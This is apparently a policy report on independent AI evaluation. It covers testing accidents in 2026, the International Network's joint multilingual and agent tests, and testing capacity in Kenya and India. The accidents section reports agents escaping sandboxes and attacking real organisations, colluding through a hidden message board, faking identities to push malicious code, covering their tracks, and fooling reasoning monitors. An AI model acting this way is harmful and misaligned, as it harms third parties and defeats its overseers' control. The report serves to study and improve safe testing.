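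METR can resist such pressure better than most evaluators because it relies on donations and refuses fees. A small security company that gets its income from three or four developers has much less freedom. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still needs a workable way to fund evaluators. If developers paid a levy into a fund that chose the evaluators, their money would support testing without letting each company pick its own evaluator.

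A company's control over the scope of an assessment is harder to notice than its control over the report's text. An assessor can publish an honest, uncensored report on one training run while the serious problem is in another. Four respected names on OpenAI's list could then give the public more confidence than the four projects justify. The right to explain redactions doesn't help much, because an assessor can't describe evidence it never knew existed.

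Only insiders can see enough, but that supports access more than company control. Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for the regulator, and a bank can't choose them, narrow their questions or end their visit. Governments could give public evaluators the same desks, laptops and access that METR now has, with a legal right to stay. Governments would need many more skilled people than most institutes employ, or they could appoint groups such as METR to do the work for them.

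## Testing accidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, during hacking tests run by AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and the private evaluator Irregular, AI agents attacked people and organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. The testers had asked the agents to break into simulated targets, usually with the models' cyber filters off, and had not meant them to attack real ones.

### AISI's incident

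According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. As was then usual, it gave the agents internet access and had the developers' cyber filters switched off. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs (8 per cent). Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

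Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

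One agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found them and used what it had left behind. Because the runs were not independent, 8 per cent is a poor estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere.

In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, so going beyond the intended scope wrongly appeared to the agent to be the only way to solve the task. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to require that instruction. AISI admits it was too slow to reconsider whether open internet access was still an acceptable risk.

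AISI had already had a warning when a model tried to get into AISI's own systems, in an incident that also involved a misconfigured task and an open internet connection. AISI described the attempt in its 21 July report on cheating.

The activity began on a Saturday, but AISI received no alert until Tuesday morning. The alert came from general network monitoring because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. Staff then ended every run within an hour. Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly", which is true only of its response to the alert.

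### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's accident came two weeks earlier and was much larger. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in one of its internal cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Unlike AISI's agents, which had been given an open connection, OpenAI's had to escape from a closed environment. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied them with software packages, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents.

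OpenAI initially reported that agents had retrieved benchmark answers in an unintended way. METR's independent inquiry, published on 26 August, gave a more worrying account. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

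If agents can exchange messages, all of them can use a weakness that one finds, so the chance of an escape grows with the number of agents. Testers therefore have to separate agents from one another as well as from the internet.

### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic and Irregular

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth case, from January. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The same outside partner had built all of these evaluations.

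Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. An unreleased research model broke into third-party accounts but stopped once it identified them as real. Stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic replayed the run. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real targets after failing to abort its task.

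OpenAI reported a similar accident in a test run by Irregular. The model had been told it was offline, and the made-up name of its target matched a real website, which it attacked. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* includes Meta and Google among the companies that have disclosed incidents, and their cases also came from Irregular's tests. The firm said that its customers' public disclosures all traced to the same issue in one evaluation scenario. Sharing a test saves each customer from building its own, but one mistake in it can cause accidents at several companies.

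### How the accidents came to light

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | Hugging Face found the intrusion | General network monitoring | Search of old transcripts |
| Time from the end of the activity to public disclosure | 3 days, by Hugging Face | 7 days | More than 7 months for the oldest case |
| Outside investigator | METR, with Redwood Research | METR (planned in August) | METR, for at least eight weeks |
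| Main changes | No live internet in frontier training, wider monitoring | Internet access only where justified, live monitoring | Live monitors that block actions, conditions for outside testers |

Monitoring designed for the tests caught none of these accidents. Victims do not reliably notice them either. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing until the company told them. There may well be other cases that neither the tester nor the victim has found. A second independent tester reported more incidents on the day AISI disclosed its own, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

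Anthropic's fourth case is a good argument for outside inquiries. The company's first search missed a set of transcripts, and staff discovered them only while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case of similar severity. This is fairly reassuring, although the company relied on its own model for the review.

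The first accounts were less accurate because they were published quickly. In July Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures and suggested that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Publishing early was still the better choice because it let other testers check their own similar set-ups.

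AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about nine weeks while it tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and revised how it designs evaluations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI now disconnects the computers it uses for frontier training from the internet and has teams of its strongest models try to escape, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

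### Why instructions were not enough

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of why Mythos 5 had attacked real people in AISI's test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation as a simulation. They gave the model a summary of its actions so far and either let it continue or asked it whether the attack would do harm. The Indian Express reported that the model attacked just as often even when the researchers edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

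In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 frequently concluded for invalid reasons that its targets were simulated. When asked directly, it often said an attack would harm real people, but it attacked anyway. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

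This reasoning can also mislead a model's monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the malicious package because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, although Anthropic tested them on incidents it already knew about.

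Mythos 5 seems to be an unusually bad case, but other models have the same problem. In Anthropic's simulated version of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30 per cent of the time.

AISI's simulation with GPT-6 Astra, published on 28 September, supports the same conclusion. With its cyber filters off, Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope.

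Unlike the two older models, Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. A person who answered "no" might have prevented many of the attacks, so the 29.2 per cent figure may overstate the risk where someone supervises the agent. The figure is more relevant to tests that run unattended overnight.

According to AISI, the main limitation is that models may notice they are in a simulation and behave differently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their advice is convincing because, in July, Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated.

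### Realistic tests and contained tests

A realistic hacking test needs tools and switched-off filters. AISI also allowed internet access because real attackers have it and so that agents could download tools. Containment makes a test somewhat less realistic, but internet access is easier to give up than the other conditions because testers can copy many of the tools into the test environment beforehand.

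A test can still measure a lot with the internet off. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that on "Zero Energy", AISI's hardest range so far, GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its offline runs and GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 that were not cut short, but GPT-5.6 Sol never finished. AISI had made another setup error, which gave the models more access to the simulated network than it intended. This made the results harder to interpret but did not give the agents a way to reach outsiders. Testers will keep making mistakes like this, so containment has to work even when the test is set up wrongly.

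Closed tests can't show how well an agent would research a newly discovered flaw online or deceive a real person. Testers can simulate websites and people, but a model may detect the simulation. Models that are repeatedly told that everything around them is simulated may also act as if this were true when a connection has been left open by mistake. Testers can reduce this risk by listing the systems an agent may attack. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four cases included such a list.

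### What a new institute needs before it receives a model

On 16 October the US centre, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, a set of ten voluntary practices. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. AISI's accident fits this definition even though AISI had not written its limits down. The Opus 4.7 case is harder to classify, because a developer could argue that it had instructed the model to attack a company of that name.

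The three agencies want operators to expect that agents will often find misconfigurations. They say operators should limit network access to an approved list, have a policy for shutting agents down if a monitor fails, and check every layer of containment before restarting. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should start or resume a test only if senior leaders accept the risk, and should voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to the US centre.

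Some tests need less protection than this. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, focuses on tests in which an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or in which the tester has weakened the model's safeguards. That is a sensible threshold for a new institute, which could start by asking an ordinary chatbot questions in a local language. This would put no outside system at risk.

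Above that threshold, the institute should assume that an agent will eventually go out of bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 runs in July. If every run independently carried that risk, the chance of at least one such run in 100 would be 1 − (34/35)¹⁰⁰, or about 94 per cent.

The first requirement should be a test environment with no route to the internet, and staff should confirm this from inside the environment before every series of runs. Trying to open an outside website would probably have exposed the fault in all four of Anthropic's cases. A gateway that allows only approved connections is more flexible but less safe for a beginner, because an agent can attack the gateway program. OpenAI's agents escaped through a program of that kind.

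The institute also needs a live monitor that blocks actions outside the test's scope, and a shutdown procedure that staff have practised. The runs in Anthropic's cases lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a small team can't watch every one. The institute's system should stop the agent automatically if the monitor fails or nobody responds to an alarm. Before a run, someone should confirm that the task can be solved within the test's scope and that no fictional target shares a name with a real one.

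The last minimum requirement is record-keeping. SC Media's commentary argues that evaluators should be able to tell a customer months later whether the customer's test used a faulty configuration. The institute should therefore keep the transcripts and settings of every run. It should also decide in advance who will notify victims and the developer. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the institute can avoid the much harder job of protecting the model's weights.

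AISI's accident happened because it had chosen to leave the connection open, not because it lacked sophisticated defences. A new institute can avoid the same accident by closing the connection, even with far fewer staff. The Hugging Face attack is a better reason to doubt that a new institute could test safely, because an unknown flaw can defeat a careful tester. The institute can reduce that risk by running fewer agents at once and testing its sandbox with the escape benchmark that AISI published in March, but it can't eliminate the risk.

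Someone also has to decide whether the institute meets the minimum. Anthropic now sets conditions for outside partners that want to run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. This is reasonable after what its models did, but a developer could also use strict conditions to keep out an institute it doesn't want to work with. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help develop common practices without imposing them on developers. If governments agreed on a public standard for testers and had a national cyber agency check each institute against it, developers would find it harder to use security as an excuse for refusing access.

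## The International Network's joint tests

The International Network links ten public institutes and offices that test AI. Between November 2024 and July 2025 its members published three joint testing exercises, which they ran mainly to learn how to test together. In 2026 they published guidance for other evaluators but, as of October, had not published another exercise.

### The Network's founding and change of name

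Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the Network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Italy and Germany had signed the Seoul statement and were potential members, but neither was among the ten founding members that met in San Francisco that November. At that meeting, the Network announced a joint statement on risk assessment and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, according to a NIST fact sheet.

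The mission statement of 21 November committed members to very little. They planned to work towards common testing practices, which "may include" joint exercises, and to share their own test results "as appropriate", so a member could withhold all its results without breaking the commitment.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became coordinator, a role that in 2026 included turning members' discussions into written guidance. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described the new name as a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

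The official explanation is that the new name describes the network's work. This is largely true of the joint tests, whose reports all focus more on method than on findings about safety. The old name also no longer matched the names of several members, since Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names earlier that year, and the French and European bodies had never used the word.

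A more sceptical reading of the name change is that members gave up a shared purpose to suit governments that had lost interest in it, especially the US government. No public record shows that the US asked for the change. But the 2024 mission statement focused on understanding risks and minimising harm, while the 2025 announcement put much more emphasis on trust and the adoption of AI. All three joint exercises came before the name change, and the Network's work since then could apply to almost any kind of AI measurement. This supports the sceptics' view of the Network's direction, although the new name did not change what members were already doing.

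### Who ran what

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and hacking, 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | Singapore, UK, US | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Four unnamed models |
| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9 |
| Test items | Three public benchmarks | 699 prompts in English, over 6,000 translations, two hacking benchmarks | 156 tasks per language, 119 hacking tasks |
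| Other members that ran models | None named | Australia | Australia, EU AI Office, France, South Korea |

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records every member's role in each exercise. In all three, the leading institutes also ran the models. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs, although both translated test items and graded answers. The reports on the exercises may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work, and Adan and colleagues could not tell whether Canada had chosen its role.

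Countries could take part before they had set up an institute. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that Australia ran tests in the second exercise with help from researchers at five outside organisations, months before it announced its own institute. The United States contributed to the analysis of the second exercise but did not take part in the third, although it attended the directors' meeting in Vancouver where members discussed the results, according to the department.

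### The pilot

In October and November 2024, teams from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer; and MMMLU, a test of knowledge in 14 languages. The teams wanted to see whether they would get the same scores, so it mattered little that the first two tests were probably too easy to distinguish between good models.

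On GSM8K, the American, British and Singaporean teams all showed the model eight worked examples before each problem and let it reason step by step, but their results differed by more than 5 percentage points. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that the teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how each program picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text the model could write. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, compared with 96.4 ± 0.5 for the American team and 94.8 ± 0.6 for the British.

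The American and British scores still differed by 1.6 points. GSM8K's public test set has 1,319 problems, and for a test of that size the ± figures are about one standard error. The standard error of the gap would then be √(0.5² + 0.6²), or about 0.8 points. The gap is about twice that, and it could be due to chance or to another undiscovered difference in the set-up.

The spread was larger on SQuAD2.0, although no team had made a mistake. The American team's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the British team. The Americans had spent more time on their prompt, gave the model detailed instructions and let it reason before answering, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. The American score is a better guide to what the model can do, and the other two may be closer to what a casual user would get. A government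 that saw only one score would not know which of these it reflected.

Only the American team ran MMMLU. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the team wrote its step-by-step reasoning examples in English for every language, which may have widened the gap.

### Ten languages

Members presented the second exercise in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of its language tests. The members started with 699 English prompts: 251 attempts to jailbreak the model, 148 about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. They translated these, in some cases only partly, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

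Singapore ran Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 on Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit. A third language model judged whether each answer was acceptable. Each institute then had people grade the answers in the languages it was responsible for, and the published rates use the human grade wherever the two disagreed.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time and the other 73.7 per cent. Vij and colleagues do not reveal which was which. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and they were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half the jailbreak attempts acceptably. Unexpectedly, English did worse on privacy than the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

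The judge disagreed with human graders on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 per cent in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin. Most often, the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. For example, one user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model explained how such hair must be stored and recommended getting legal advice. The judge rated this answer factual and suitably cautious, but the human grader thought it encouraged the user to run the test.

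The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the summary for the Paris meeting, had linked such errors especially to languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The full figures do not fit this explanation well. Japanese had the highest rate of disagreement, and Kiswahili was among the four languages with rates of 5 per cent or less. Some of the variation may come from the human graders, since most languages had only a few.

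The main results come from a single run in each language, although a few repeat runs in English and Japanese were consistent. Translation caused subtler problems. The Canadian team graded the Cantonese answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts no longer tested anything, such as one about the copyright in T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", which expired in Canada in 2016.

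Britain led a separate set of hacking tests on Mistral Large. It ran each of the 40 capture-the-flag tasks in the Cybench benchmark ten times in English and ten times in Korean, for a total of 800 attempts. It also ran 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark ten times each. The summary gives no success rates, but it reports that using the same software, Inspect, and the same prompting strategy from the start saved the time members had spent reconciling results in the pilot.

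### Agents with tools

The third exercise came out in July 2025, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking.

For the first part, members prepared 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools in English and translated them into eight languages, dropping Cantonese and Malay from the earlier set and adding Hindi. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others tested for agent hijacking by hiding a malicious instruction in a file or web page. A third group were ordinary requests that an agent could easily handle unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

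The larger model, which had closed weights, passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language. The smaller, open-weight model passed between 14 and 35 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the much better ones for chatbots in the previous exercise, because an agent could fail for reasons other than dangerous behaviour, such as refusing a harmless request or being unable to complete one for technical reasons. About 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English ended in such a technical failure.

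An agent could also look safe because it was bad at carrying out instructions. Both models looked safer in Farsi than in English when the user was harmless, even if someone had planted a malicious instruction. The Canadian team suspected that the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, because their tools failed more often and they left harmful tasks half finished. If so, the models will become less safe in Farsi as they get better at it.

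Grading was harder than in the previous exercise. One judge model disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than the human graders. The human graders also disagreed with one another about what counted as harm, for instance when an agent sent a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

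In the hacking part, the British, European and Australian teams tested two open-weight models on Cybench and on 79 easier tasks called Intercode, with ten attempts at each. They varied the prompt, the tools, the token limit and the "temperature", which controls how random the output is. Few of these changes made much difference. The choice of benchmark mattered most. In one baseline, the better model solved about 68 per cent of Intercode and 11 per cent of Cybench.

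Doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million hardly helped. The better model used up its token budget in 81 per cent of its failed attempts at Cybench, but it mostly repeated itself without making progress. AISI later found that newer models make much better use of a large budget, so the advice to find the point where extra tokens stop helping remains more useful than the figure of 2.5 million.

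Faulty test environments may have made the scores too low. A keyword search found signs of a fault, such as a missing file or a broken connection, in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. One task's instructions named the wrong file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The published report is also inconsistent about the effect of a higher temperature, which hurt Model E according to the detailed analysis but Model F according to the summary of findings.

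### Why scores from different countries are hard to compare

The pilot's disagreements came from differences in prompts and code, which institutes can align. Errors by an automated judge are harder to remove, because they can vary by language even if every institute uses the same judge. These errors can hide a real difference between languages.

Suppose two institutes test the same model, one in language A and the other in language B. The model misbehaves in 10 per cent of cases in A and 15 per cent in B. The judge catches 90 per cent of the misbehaviour in A but only 60 per cent in B, and in both languages it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good answers. If p is the true rate of misbehaviour, s the share that the judge catches and f the share of good answers it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

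m = p × s + (1 − p) × f

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of misbehaviour | 10% | 15% |
| Misbehaviour the judge catches | 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% | 0.15 × 0.60 = 9% |
| Good answers it wrongly flags | 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% | 0.85 × 0.05 = 4.25% |
| Measured rate | 13.5% | 13.3% |

The model misbehaves 50% more often in language B, but the two institutes would report almost the same rate. Testing more prompts wouldn't help, because both estimates would converge on the wrong values.

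An institute that knows how often its judge errs can work backwards:

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

For language B this gives (0.1325 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or 15 per cent, as it should. Estimating s and f is difficult because people have to grade a sample of the answers. If they graded 200 answers in language B and found 30 cases of misbehaviour, of which the judge had caught 18, the estimate of s would be 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 42 to 75 per cent. The corrected rate of misbehaviour could then be between about 12 and 22 per cent, even if the institute knew f and the judge's reported rate exactly.

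The Network's main statistic is the share of cases in which the judge and people disagreed, which would be 5.5 per cent in language A and 10.3 per cent in language B. It is useful as a warning, but it combines missed harm with false alarms, and the correction needs a separate figure for each. The direction of the error matters because the judges tended to be lenient in most languages but strict in Mandarin.

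Members avoided this problem by basing their headline figures on human grading, but small groups of people may read the same instructions differently. Teams can also calculate pass rates differently. For the same model in English, the Canadian team cites a pass rate of 57.1 per cent and the French team cites 60 per cent. The report doesn't explain the gap, which might come from how each team treated tasks that were impossible to grade.

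Chance also adds noise to the results. If the tasks are a fair sample of a larger set, a pass rate near one half on 156 tasks has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 8 points either way. Many of the gaps between languages in the third exercise are smaller than that.

### From exercises to guidance

In February 2026 the members set out what they agreed on, in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. There are eight points. Evaluators should:

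- decide what an evaluation is for before they design it;
- publish their methods so that others can repeat the test;
- match the effort they put into elicitation to the purpose;
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- state the uncertainty and make the test resemble real use;
- consider different languages and cultures.

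The exercises had shown why these rules were needed. The three scores on SQuAD2.0 differed because the teams had put different amounts of effort into elicitation, and members found the faulty environments in the hacking tests by reading transcripts. Still, most of the rules are uncontroversial, and a critic could fairly ask why ten governments needed more than a year to agree on them.

The Network's report on agents names none of the models tested, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. Its report on tests in ten languages names two models but doesn't match the results to them. Anonymity kept attention on method and probably made it easier for members to publish without seeming to rank companies. But a hospital choosing between those two models would learn only that one was considerably safer, not which one.

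Members and the companies at the meeting had not settled how to test whole systems, what to disclose, what to prioritise or how flexible a standard report template should be. They had also not settled whether evaluators should use "risk models", which explain how the thing they measure could lead to harm.

The first guide to best practice followed in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide is for third-party evaluators and complements an existing NIST document. The guide covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, make results comparable, improve elicitation step by step, keep logs and find bugs. Its advice on comparability covers the settings used to produce answers and the criteria used to score them, both of which had caused problems in the pilot.

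The guide is voluntary, and it is too new for anyone to know whether it works. The members could find out with few resources by repeating the pilot with three teams that had not spoken to one another. Each team would follow the guide to test the same model, and the members would then check how close the scores were.

Three members also wrote papers on the open questions. Singapore wrote about testing a complete AI system, such as a customer-service assistant with its tools and filters, rather than the model alone. It advises testers to identify the relevant risks, build a realistic environment and representative test data, and measure both the result and how the system reached it. It also recommends grading with a combination of fixed rules, model judges and people, which makes sense given how the judges performed in the agent tests.

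Canada's paper argues for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but says testers should withhold details about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, hacking datasets and successful jailbreaks, because they could help attackers or leak into training data. These exceptions are sensible, but they cover much of what AISI and the US centre do. For the most dangerous capabilities, an institute would have to trust a foreign colleague's result or get the details in confidence.

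The French paper covers testing with limited time, money, computing power and expertise. It recommends that testers first establish which decision their work will inform and what result would change it, then start with a light test and go deeper only if the results give them reason to. This advice is useful for most of the Network's members, which are small. But a light test can easily miss an ability, so a small institute should give more weight to a worrying result than to a reassuring one.

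### No joint test of an unreleased model

There is no public evidence that the Network has jointly tested a frontier model before its release. The pilot and the language exercise used open-weight models that were already available. One of the unnamed agents in the third exercise had closed weights, but nothing in the report suggests it was unreleased. Adan and colleagues looked for later exercises and found none published by October 2026.

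Two members, AISI and the US centre, together tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release in 2024, and Kimi K3 in July 2026 before its developer published the weights. The mission statement and every later announcement describe the full network's work as building shared methods, and none mentions shared access to unreleased models, although the ten members could have run such a test in secret.

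Open-weight models made it easier for the institutes to learn to test together, because every member could run the same model without asking a developer, and the institutes could publish their findings. Testing an unreleased model would involve trade secrets, security requirements and, since the dispute of September 2026, possible objections from the US government. Each additional institute with access would also increase the risk of the model or the results leaking.

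The Network has practised on models well behind the frontier. Because these models were already public, its members could spend weeks exchanging code and logs, and they now know how to reconcile their scores that way. They have not shown that they could do the same in the week or two that developers often allow before a launch, with a model that only some members are allowed to access.

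## Kenya, India and testing capacity in the Global South

Kenya is the only African member of the International Network and, according to Dias, the only developing country in it. India and China have public AI safety institutes or agencies but are not members. Most other developing countries have no institute and no early access to frontier models, although many of their citizens use the released versions. India accounts for 16 per cent of visits to ChatGPT and Brazil for 5.8 per cent, the largest shares after the United States.

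"Global South" here means the economies that the International Monetary Fund classes as emerging or developing, which is also how Dias uses the term. This definition excludes Singapore and South Korea but includes China, even though China has frontier developers. It covers both India, which could pay for a well-equipped testing laboratory, and many of the poorest countries, which could not.

### Kenya's seat in the Network

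Kenya takes part in the Network through the Office of the Special Envoy on Technology. President William Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as envoy in March 2024, and Thigo spoke for Kenya at the Network's founding meeting, as Kenya News Agency reported. *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* (Opoku, 2026) describes the office as a diplomatic mission for emerging technologies, housed within the president's office and the foreign affairs department. The office mainly does diplomacy, although the Network calls its members technical organisations.

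Kenya joined the international network of AI safety institutes before it had decided to build an institute of its own. It launched a national AI strategy four months later, in March 2025. The strategy foresees safety audits and says that Kenya may "potentially" develop a national AI risk and safety institute, according to *Kenya’s Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan* by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

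Opoku admires the office but gives no figures for its staff or testing budget. The sum in the headline of The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*, about $1.2 billion, is for the country's AI ambitions as a whole. Most of the money for AI research in Kenya still comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council (2026). A Kenyan institute funded the same way might have to test its own donors' products.

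Kenya handled the Kiswahili translation and grading in the Network's multilingual tests, work that needs native speakers more than computers. Vij and colleagues found more gibberish and invented content in Kiswahili than in languages with more training data.

Even a good Kiswahili test covers only some of what Kenyans speak. Chenai Chair, director of the Masakhane African Languages Hub, said in February 2026 that people in Nairobi speak very differently from people on the coast around Mombasa (transcript in Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026).

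Opoku argues that other African countries lack coordination more than resources, and that they could copy Kenya's approach. This is plausible for diplomacy, since Kenya has won a seat on a UN advisory body and led the first UN resolution on AI's environmental effects without needing a laboratory. It is much less plausible for testing, which needs engineers, graders and computers every month. Kenya also has a partnership with Britain on AI safety, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*. That could bring Kenya training and software, but probably not access to unreleased models.

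### India's institute

India has far more researchers than Kenya, but they are spread across many places. Abhishek Singh, a leader of the government's IndiaAI Mission, said at the same February event that testing expertise was limited and existed in certain institutions. He named the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, which Balaraman Ravindran heads. A new civil-society network for the Global South brings together the government's institute and the research centres. CeRAI is one of the network's founders, Ravindran sits on its scientific council, and the organisers planned to give the government's institute a seat on the steering committee.

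Starting this way costs little because the centres already have staff and equipment. As in Japan, the difficulty will probably be that the institute can't direct the laboratories it relies on. A university team has its own grants and deadlines, and a seat on a committee doesn't oblige it to test a model the week it comes out.

India's most concrete result so far is the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, which Singh's team negotiated for the February 2026 summit. Major developers promised to share data on how people use their models and to work on multilingual benchmarks. Usage data could be very valuable to a country without early access to the models, because it would show which languages and tasks to test first. But Singh asked how the companies would share the data and how anyone would ensure compliance.

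India has no formal part in the International Network's joint tests. The Network could benefit from Indian graders, because its automated judges did badly in Telugu and Hindi. India works directly with Kenya, and Thigo's office co-hosted a meeting in Nairobi before the summit, according to *HC’s Speech during AI Summit Pre-event* (High Commission of India in Nairobi, 2026).

Dias reports that India initially allocated about $2 million to trust and safety in AI, and Brazil about $7 million. She compares this with 2025 allocations of $82 million for the US institute, $65 million for the British one, $51 million for the EU's and $36.5 million for Canada's. These figures probably exaggerate the gap. The Canadian sum is equivalent to about C$50 million, which Canada is spreading over five years. The US centre has only about $15 million this year. India's $2 million would still be less than a seventh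 of that, although Indian salaries are lower.

### A research network outside government

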